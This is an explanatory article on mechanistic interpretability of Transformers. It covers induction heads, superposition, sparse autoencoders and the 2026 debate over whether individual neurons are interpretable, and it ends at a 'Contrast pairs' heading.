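# Mechanistic interpretability of Transformers: identifying the algorithms they run during inference

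## What it means for a Transformer to run an algorithm

A Transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models, including those that power ChatGPT and Claude. Given a stretch of text, these models compute a probability for every possible next piece of text. Engineers choose the architecture and write the training program, but nobody writes the procedure that the finished model uses to get from a question to an answer. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The model's procedure is implicit in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training.

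Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the algorithm that a Transformer runs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues stated this aim early on in Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They compared reverse engineering a Transformer's computations in detail to trying to turn a compiled binary (the machine code that a processor runs) back into source code that a person can read. They hoped this would help explain the safety problems of current models and perhaps anticipate those of future ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the field as translating inner computations into algorithms that humans can understand. These are descriptions of an ambition,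 and the 2021 paper covered only toy models of at most two layers, at a time when GPT-3 had 96.

### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the model from its input to a prediction of what comes next. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 in the models Elhage and colleagues studied). A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each position in the text then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, with hundreds of dimensions in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer reads from these vectors and adds its result back to them, which is the only way layers pass information to each other.

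A standard layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones. At position $i$, a head multiplies the residual vector $x_i$ by one matrix to get a "query", and multiplies the vector $x_j$ at each position up to $i$ by another matrix to get a "key". The better a key matches the query, the higher the score of that position. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that are positive and sum to one. The head then adds

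$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

to the residual stream at position $i$. Two separate things happen in this formula. The weights $A_{ij}$ settle which positions the head reads from, or "attends to", while the matrices $W_O W_V$ settle what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues built their whole analysis on this separation, because it allows a researcher to ask the two questions one at a time.

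The second part of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies the results by a second matrix, and adds the output to the residual stream. Each number the nonlinear function produces is the activation of one neuron. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and the MLP layers together contain about two thirds of a standard Transformer's parameters.

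After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

The procedure that trains the model is also an algorithm, written by people. It runs the model on a piece of text, measures how little probability the model gave to the token that came next (the "loss"), shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this many times. Knowing this procedure reveals little about what the trained weights compute. Mechanistic interpretability studies the algorithms that the trained model runs during inference, when the weights no longer change.

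When generating text, a Transformer runs one forward pass per token and adds each new token to the input of the next pass. A procedure might therefore finish within a single pass or continue over hundreds, with intermediate results written out in the text. Most methods for finding the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour explain the computation behind one token. Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as still hard to isolate and summarise.

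### Variables and steps

In mechanistic interpretability, an algorithm is a description of a computation as named variables and the steps that compute each variable from the others. Anyone who has a Transformer's weights can write out every multiplication it performs, but a list of billions of multiplications is not the kind of description a programmer wants when reverse-engineering a binary.

The difference shows up even in tiny models. Elhage and colleagues rewrote a Transformer with a single attention layer as a set of lookup tables that link tokens directly to tokens. A single table had about 2.5 billion entries. The researchers concluded that no algorithmic mystery remained in the model, but that nobody could hold it in their head.

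*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a neural network to a compiled program. The parameters correspond to the program's binary, the architecture to the processor, and the activations (the numbers that appear during a forward pass) to the computer's memory. Olah's central point is that a program's steps and variables must be understood together. A line of code such as `y = x + 5` means nothing to a reader who does not know what `x` and `y` stand for. Someone who reverse engineers a binary must therefore work out how to divide the memory into variables before the instructions make sense, and someone who reverse engineers a network must do the same with its activations.

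A **feature**, the network's counterpart to a variable, is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents, often as a direction in activation space. A **circuit** is the subset of the model's components and connections that produces a given behaviour. Many neurons are **polysemantic**, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things instead of standing for one feature. The leading explanation is **superposition**, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers have demonstrated superposition in toy models, but there are competing explanations for polysemantic neurons. Features with overlapping directions interfere with one another, but as *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* notes, the interference need not hurt performance if each feature is rarely active.

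### Marr's three levels

Cognitive scientists faced the same problem much earlier with the brain, and adopted a vocabulary for it from the neuroscientist David Marr. In 1982, Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. The computational level covers the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level covers the representations and procedure the system uses to solve that problem, and the implementation level covers how a physical system carries out that procedure.

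Marr's example was a cash register. The laws of arithmetic explain why, on every cash register, the total doesn't depend on the order of the items. They don't determine whether a particular machine adds in decimal or binary, which is a matter for the algorithmic level, or whether it uses gears or transistors, which is a matter of implementation.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) applies Marr's levels of analysis to language models. It treats the weights, heads and neurons as the implementation, rather than the chips underneath. It stresses that a language model's algorithms come out of training and have no obvious location in the network, unlike those of older rule-based AI. To find them, it mostly recommends tools from psychology, such as studying patterns of errors and judgments of similarity. Mechanistic interpretability also studies the algorithmic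 level, but it starts with the network's parts and tries to identify the procedure they carry out.

### The induction head

The standard first example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer attention-only models. It is small enough to describe completely at all three levels.

The problem is to continue a repetition. If the text so far contains "A B" and later "A" again, a good guess for the next token is B. This is often useful for predicting ordinary text, since names and phrases recur. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines the problem as outputting, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none.

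The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which can be called `prev`:

1. At every position *j*, set `prev[j]` to the token at position *j* − 1.
2. At the current position, find an earlier *j* where `prev[j]` equals the current token.
3. Raise the logit of the token at *j*.

Suppose that the text runs "Mrs Potter met Mr Dursley and Mrs", with each word as one token. At the last position the variables look like this:

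| Position | Token | `prev` | Equal to current token "Mrs"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none | no |
| 2 | Potter | Mrs | **yes** |
| 3 | met | Potter | no |
| 4 | Mr | met | no |
| 5 | Dursley | Mr | no |
| 6 | and | Dursley | no |
| 7 | Mrs | and | no |

The match is at position 2, so "Potter" becomes more likely.

The implementation uses two attention heads in different layers. A head in the first layer carries out step 1 by attending to the preceding position and copying that token's identity into a separate part of the residual stream. A head in the second layer computes its keys from that part and its query from the current token. Its attention score is therefore highest at the position whose preceding token matches the current one, and its copying matrices pass the token at that position to the logits. Strictly speaking, only the second head is the "induction head", but it depends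 entirely on the first. When there is no match, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has little effect.

Elhage and colleagues tested this on sequences of random tokens, each sequence repeated three times. Knowledge of ordinary language could not help with random tokens, but the heads still attended to the right places. This is good evidence that the model applies a general rule to whatever A and B happen to be, rather than relying on a memorised table of which words tend to follow which.

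The three steps capture the basic structure, but real induction heads match on more than the single preceding token. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in their software, and the corrected analysis showed that two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a similar finding in a comment published with Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss survived. For the first head, perfect attention to the preceding token recovered 99%. For the induction head, the simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and a rule that also allowed for matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10 percentage points. Redwood's *Causal scrubbing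 results on induction heads* applied a different test to a two-layer model and found that a naive version of the hypothesis explained only 35% of the loss, while a slightly more general version explained 89%.

Transformers can solve this problem in more than one way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2. There, the earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and fetches its position. The later head shifts that position forward by one and attends to the result. The task and output are the same, but the intermediate variable is now a position in the text instead of the identity of a token. In Marr's terms, the two models agree at the computational level and differ at the algorithmic level, and someone who looked only at their outputs might never notice the difference.

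### Why it takes two layers

An attention head scores a position by comparing a vector from the current position with one from the candidate position. In the first layer, each vector encodes only its own token and perhaps its place in the text. When the current token is A, a first-layer head can easily find an earlier A, but it can copy only A from there. It can't identify B as the token that followed A, because B's vector doesn't yet record that A came before it. An earlier layer has to add that information to B's vector before a head can use it.

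One-layer models use cruder rules of the form "if *keep* appeared earlier and the current token is *in*, make *mind* more likely to come next". These rules have a characteristic error, which is that a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely, because the head computes where to attend separately from what to output.

Olsson and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the architecture so that each head could blend the key at every position with the key at the position before it. Without this change, the first layer has to provide the information about the previous position. One-layer models with the change showed the jump in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models showed it earlier in training than usual.

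Sanford and colleagues proved that for a one-layer Transformer to solve the task on every sequence of length $n$, the product $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$, where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the dimension of the vectors and $p$ the number of bits of precision. A two-layer Transformer can solve it with a constant number of heads and dimensions, and with precision that grows only as the logarithm of $n$.

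The proof uses the model to send a message from Alice to Bob. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice does not know which. If she may send only one message, it must contain at least $k$ bits. Alice's bits are placed in a sequence with a slot before each one, and Bob puts a question mark in the slot before the bit he wants. The sequence ends in another question mark, so a model that solves the induction task outputs Bob's bit. But in a single layer, the attention sum at the last position splits into a part that depends on Alice's tokens and a part that depends on Bob's. Alice can compress her part into a few numbers per head, about $hmp$ bits in total. If the model works, this message is enough for Bob to recover his bit, so $hmp$ cannot be much smaller than $k$, which is about half of $n$.

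The theorem concerns what happens as texts get longer. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads per layer, 768 dimensions and a context of 8,192 tokens. At that size $hm$ alone is above 9,000, so the bound does not rule out a one-layer solution. The simpler argument about what a first-layer head can compare, together with the altered architecture, better explains why the trained one-layer models never formed induction heads.

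### From small models to large ones

In 2022 Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most of the in-context learning in Transformers of any size. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting better as it gets further into a text, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. They studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

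In every model with more than one layer, this measure jumped early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss), as induction heads formed. In small models, researchers also removed heads one at a time, which is called ablation. In those without MLP layers, the ablations showed that almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. In those with MLP layers, induction heads still clearly contributed, but "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" treats the evidence that they accounted for most of it as only suggestive.

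Olsson and colleagues did not run such ablations on the large models, partly because of the cost. The evidence for those models was mostly the coincidence in time, seen in about 15 snapshots per model, which they rated as "medium" and "correlational". They also offered an alternative explanation, that models may learn at that moment to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads being only one of several mechanisms that appear together.

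Later work is evidence against the broad claim, at least for in-context learning in the usual sense of picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate, in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two kinds of head are largely distinct, but a head that scores high on one measure tends to score fairly high on the other, so removing induction heads can easily damage the other mechanism too. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads reduced it much more, and the gap widened with model size.

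The result reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function vector heads, though the difference was smaller in the larger of these models. Olsson and colleagues had acknowledged in 2022 that their measure differed from few-shot learning, but many readers treated the two as the same. Induction heads exist in large models and help them predict repeated text, but they are probably not how those models learn a task from examples. They may still help that ability develop during training, since Yin and Steinhardt saw many induction heads turn into function vector heads and never saw the reverse.

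## Explaining neurons versus explaining algorithms

Many attempts to understand a Transformer start with its neurons. A researcher collects texts that strongly activate a neuron and describes what they have in common. A more thorough description also covers how the activation affects the rest of the model. For example, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that fires on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the text is about inequality, and that feeds into other neurons related to social class and shares of wealth.

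An algorithm also has to specify the order of the steps and how each step combines the variables. Researchers first found induction heads in an attention-only model, which has no MLP layers and therefore no neurons. The model still runs a three-step algorithm, which neuron descriptions cannot explain.

Even in a model that has neurons, accurate descriptions of them can fail to show which algorithm the model runs. Suppose that one neuron fires on French text, another on text about food, and a third, in a later layer, on French text about food. The third neuron might combine the other two, or it might respond directly to words like *fromage* and *boulangerie* without using the other two. All three descriptions are true in both cases. A researcher could find out which is happening by switching off the "French" neuron and checking whether the "French food" neuron still fires. This experiment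 tests the connections between neurons, which more careful descriptions of each neuron would not reveal.

### The microprocessor study

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the unit-by-unit approach on a machine whose algorithm is already known. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Hobbyists had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors connect, and built a simulator that gives the voltage on every wire at every moment. Jonas and Kording recorded from the simulator while the chip started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which gave them better data than any neuroscientist has about a brain.

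They also knew what a correct answer would look like, and it would include little about individual transistors. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, changes its registers or memory accordingly, and moves on to the next instruction. If the instruction is to add two numbers, an arithmetic unit does so with a chain of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

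None of the methods recovered it. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, much as cells in the visual system respond to brightness. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that these transistors had no direct role in setting that brightness. An accurate description of when each transistor switched on would therefore have been misleading about what it did.

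They then disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the games would still start. Disabling 1,565 of them had no effect, and disabling 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games and not others because they implement simple functions, such as addition, that one game needs during start-up and another does not. A naive observer might conclude from the same results that the chip has transistors specific to *Donkey Kong*.

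Jonas and Kording also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals. Some of these closely tracked the chip's clock and the signal that indicates whether the processor is reading from or writing to memory. Both are real variables in the machine, but finding them did not reveal the processor's algorithm, the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions.

The study gives limited support to the claim that a list of unit descriptions falls short of an algorithm. The wiring diagram and the behaviour of a single transistor together determine everything the chip does, so the information was available, but the methods tested failed to turn it into an explanation. Jonas and Kording also used whole games as their "behaviours", and acknowledged that their lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Researchers who study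 Transformers usually choose narrow tasks. A transistor is also a very small part of an algorithm, while a neuron in a language model may represent something as specific as a political slogan.

### When a neuron is a variable

That last difference is the basis for a defense of explaining neurons. Olah compares networks to programs, with either a neuron or a direction in activation space as the counterpart of a variable. Feucht and Bau (2024) point out in *Neuron Interpretation* that each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, so it is natural to suppose that individual neurons are meaningful inputs to later layers. If a researcher knows what sets a neuron's activation and what later components do with it, the neuron is a variable in the ordinary sense, and describing it describes one step of the algorithm.

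*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) presents evidence of a small algorithm in GPT-2 Small. Certain first-layer attention heads appear to compute roughly a weighted sum of the surrounding text, and MLP neurons then use this sum to detect properties of the context. One of these neurons distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. This explanation covers both the order of the steps (gather evidence, then classify) and the rule for combining the evidence. The method finds such neurons from the weights and one calibration text, even if the neurons never fire on that text.

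Sometimes a neuron makes sense only after someone has worked out the algorithm. A network that multiplies two numbers could use the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$$

with some neurons computing pieces of the first square and others pieces of the second. A researcher who varied $x$ and $y$ separately would find neurons that respond to a large $x$ and also to a large $y$, and might reasonably call them polysemantic. To someone who knows the identity, each neuron has one job.

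### Automated descriptions

In 2023 it became possible to test at scale whether ordinary neurons have useful descriptions. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 first received passages of text marked with a neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short explanation. Then, given only the explanation and some text, it guessed the activations. Each explanation's score measured how well the guesses matched the real activations.

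Most explanations scored poorly. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that about 1,000 scored at least 0.8, or roughly one neuron in 300. In a 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who started the project, put the interpretable share at about 1.7% by the team's most generous measure. According to OpenAI, GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people, but improved when GPT-4 revised them after trying to think of counterexamples. The low scores could therefore reflect a weak explainer as well as messy neurons.

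A high score also did not guarantee that the explanation described the neuron's role. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested these explanations in two stricter ways. The first test checked whether the neuron fired on all the texts that fit the explanation and on no others. The second checked whether the neuron causally mediated the concept, so that changing its activation changed the model's behaviour in the corresponding way. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates on the first test and showed little or no causal effect on the second. The causal failure is more serious when searching for algorithms, because a variable that no later step depends on is not part of the algorithm.

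### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

By then many researchers suspected that the neuron was the wrong unit of analysis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had argued in *Toy Models of Superposition* that superposition can benefit a network.

A network can represent three features in two dimensions by giving each feature an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two. It detects a feature by measuring how far the current activation points along that feature's arrow. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, −½ and −½. A nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero turns these into 1, 0 and 0, the correct values. If two features are present at once, each reads ½ instead of 1, so the scheme works well as long as features rarely occur together. Spaces with many dimensions have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially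 with the number of dimensions.

If a layer stores features in superposition, most of its neurons take part in several unrelated features, so describing the neurons one by one will not explain the layer. Superposition produces these polysemantic neurons, but other things do too, so finding them is only weak evidence of superposition. The multiplying network above has only two inputs to represent and doesn't need superposition, yet its neurons still look polysemantic.

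The practical response was to look for better units. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the MLP activations of a one-layer Transformer. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations $a$ as a combination of many candidate features, of which only a few are active at a time:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d f + b_d.$$

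ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training rewards a reconstruction $\hat a$ close to $a$ and penalises the total size of the entries of $f$, so the network learns to represent each activation with few features. Bricken and colleagues broke 512 neurons down into more than 4,000 features. Many of these were much easier to describe than the neurons, whose median score was 0 out of 14 on their interpretability rubric.

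These features come from sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activations at a single layer with a leading sparse autoencoder's reconstructions makes it predict text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Leo Gao, a co-author of the 2023 work on automated descriptions, broadly agreed, and proposed also judging sparse autoencoders by how well researchers can explain when each feature is active. If the reconstruction loses this much of the model's ability, an algorithm described in terms of its features may leave out steps that the model relies on.

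Directions in general may also lack a fixed meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he adds it to the activations. Two vectors that each steered well for their own task produced a third, unrelated behaviour when he added them together. If a direction can mean different things at different strengths, naming it is not enough to determine what the model does with it. But Hewitt built these vectors deliberately, so they are better evidence of what a model can do with a direction than of what its own features are usually like.

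### Why better units do not supply the steps

Even with a perfect set of features, researchers would still need to know which features affect which to identify an algorithm. The obvious place to look is the weights. If one feature writes the vector $w_i$ into the residual stream and a later feature reads the stream with the vector $r_j$, the direct effect of the first on the second is the dot product $r_j \cdot w_i$, which researchers call a virtual weight.

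Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why virtual weights are hard to interpret. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so the feature vectors cannot all be perpendicular, and unrelated features end up with virtual weights between them. Some of these weights are large and, from the weights alone, look just like steps of an algorithm, yet they may do no harm because the two features never occur in the same text. Anthropic researchers had earlier found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens. To study the problem, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer and scored each weight by how much it affects the output and whether it helps or hurts the model's predictions.

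Both of those scores depend on the data as well as the weights. Any account of attention does too, because the positions a head reads from change with every text. Newer tools such as transcoders and attribution graphs deal with this by tracing the links between features on one prompt at a time, but each explanation covers only that prompt.

### The return to neurons in 2026

While most of the field worked on learned features, some researchers went back to neurons with better tools. Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. Their method uses gradients to trace circuits made of neurons. If that result holds up generally, the main technical reason for training a second model such as a sparse autoencoder largely disappears, at least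 for circuit tracing.

The idea became famous in October with an essay by Cammarata, who now works at the AI interpretability company Goodfire. He calls the essay an informal working hypothesis, and argues in it that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence that convinced them of superposition.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons, and they took it to be a car stored in superposition for later layers to recover. Cammarata now points out that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. The last layer of the original InceptionV1 contained almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained the network with modern architectural improvements but the same size and training data,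 and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer to be easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. If the superposition account were right, they should have combined unrelated things.

He explains most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity as "recursive generalization". A neuron that starts by detecting the letters "iy" comes to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each extension makes sense given the one before, but the triggers would seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

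For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which matters because of how neurons work in most recent models. For a residual vector $x$, such a neuron adds

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)\,w$$

to the residual stream, where $g$, $u$ and $w$ are learned vectors. The function SiLU is close to zero unless its input is positive, so the first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor can be positive or negative. The neuron then adds a multiple of $w$ or of its opposite, and the two can have different uses.

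The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so the change between them does not show progress on one scale. The 2023 figure came from simulating activations in GPT-2 XL, and the 2026 figure is an estimate of how many jobs a pole has in a much newer model. Cammarata himself says the estimate depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. He describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have an unrelated job until he noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat". A tool that used only the preceding text had missed this.

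### Measuring how readable neurons are

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, ran more systematic tests in November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, whose MLP layers consist of many separate blocks ("experts"). A small network called a router selects a few experts for each token. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of activations among the selected experts' neurons on every forward pass, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore seems to come from its strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe. But a small increase in loss can still reflect a real drop in ability, as Bushnaq had argued about sparse autoencoders.

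Next they asked how many functions a neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, rather than comparing the texts that activate it, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. This is closer to describing an algorithm than the 2023 work was, because a mode includes the neuron's inputs and outputs within the model.

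AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Using random text makes the comparison fairly easy. For example, an article on "the 1%" is easier to distinguish from a random web page than from an article on 1% milk.

The simulation test is more demanding than the 2023 test, which scored explanations only on how well they matched a neuron's activations. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then filled in activations that a model had guessed from the neuron's description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. Tigges and colleagues accept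 that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at a neuron's output, the vector it writes to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes "John" more likely. The neuron looks incoherent if one considers only what activates it, and an automated description of when it fires does not mention the name.

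In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. When neurons' outputs were moved to different layers, they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This helps with identifying algorithms, because a step in one layer is much easier to link to a step in another if both encode information the same way. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* found that neurons picked by description steer a model about as well as vectors trained for the purpose, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

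### How many neurons a model needs

Goodfire's sparsity results cover one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%.

The share of neurons falls as models grow, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs rises about twentyfold. The same thing happened in all four families of dense models, which are those without separate experts:

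| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The study also qualifies the headline figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model has a shared expert that is always on, in addition to the experts the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert's neurons as well, the share of neurons kept under the Goodfire rule rose from about 8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered it to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent neatness came from the router, which sends each expert a narrow range of tokens. That check has not yet been run on the model Goodfire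 used.

Even if most neurons have one job, an explanation that covers each neuron can be very long. If predicting a single token takes 286,000 neurons, a perfect description of every one gives the reader a list of 286,000 entries and no summary of what the model did. Most of those neurons might contribute little to any particular behaviour, and a circuit for a narrow task could be far smaller, but researchers have to check this for each task.

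Other critics object to the scope of the claims. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that one reason for reverse engineering language models was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Figures based on ordinary text may not apply in those situations, and a weak activation that hardly affects the average loss could still matter on a rare prompt. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right,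 because explaining what a neuron is for is a small part of understanding how a model works.

### Superposition outside the neurons

One can accept much of the new evidence about neurons without giving up superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons.

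Linsefors has two main reasons. The first is that if every part of the model used overlapping directions, interference would build up from one step to the next, and she doubts that correcting the errors would be a good use of the model's capacity. The second is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP layers do. In GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons write to a stream of 1,600 dimensions, or 192 neurons for every dimension, while each neuron inside an MLP layer has its own activation. Linsefors also cites a parameter decomposition, a method that splits a model's weights into simpler parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there were neurons. If the layers held many more features than neurons, one would expect the opposite.

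These arguments are about what is likely, and only the last rests on a measurement. But they fit the other results well. They would explain why Tigges and colleagues find clean neurons in a network whose weights are as hard to read as Turner and colleagues say. A neuron could have a single clear function while its virtual weights to neurons in later layers still mix real connections with accidental ones, because all its output passes through the crowded residual stream.

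### What is at stake for finding algorithms

If Cammarata is right, researchers can use the model's own activations as the variables of an algorithm. They would not need to train a second network, and they would lose nothing in reconstruction. Explanations would also be easier to check, since switching off a neuron is a precise intervention on the real model. If he is wrong, researchers will keep searching for algorithms with learned features, as they did before the essay appeared.

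In either case, someone has to work out the steps. Neurons are also only part of a Transformer, and the dispute has little bearing on attention heads, which determine what information reaches each position. In the second kind of induction mechanism that researchers saw in GPT-2, the heads pass a different variable between them than in the standard kind, and better descriptions of MLP neurons would not reveal this difference.

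Researchers can know what a model's neurons represent without knowing what algorithm the model runs. In their work on factual recall, Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Researchers can learn from those concepts what information the model draws on, but not which of two algorithms it uses. Any one of the neurons might be enough to produce the answer, or the model might have to add up small contributions from many of them.

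## Choosing a behaviour and writing down candidate algorithms

To learn which of two algorithms a model runs, a researcher must first choose a behaviour narrow enough that they can write out both algorithms in full. The model must also perform the behaviour well, because a model that fails at a task may contain no procedure for it.

A much-studied example is indirect object identification (IOI), from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). GPT-2 Small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, so Wang and colleagues set out to explain the model's preference between the two names rather than its full prediction.

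A behaviour that suits one model may not suit another. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), GPT-2 Small gets 92% of IOI prompts right but none of the additions of numbers with up to two digits. The much larger Llama-3.1 8B gets 96% of the additions right but only 71% of the IOI prompts.

The scoring rule matters too. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied whether models follow "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". They gave credit only when a model got both sentences right. Early in training, their models always preferred the singular, which would have earned 50% if each sentence counted separately, but no model reached 2% when scored in pairs.

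Next, the researcher chooses the range of inputs the explanation should cover. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. Each name was a single token, so every word kept its position within a template and the researchers could average activations across prompts.

### Contrast pairs

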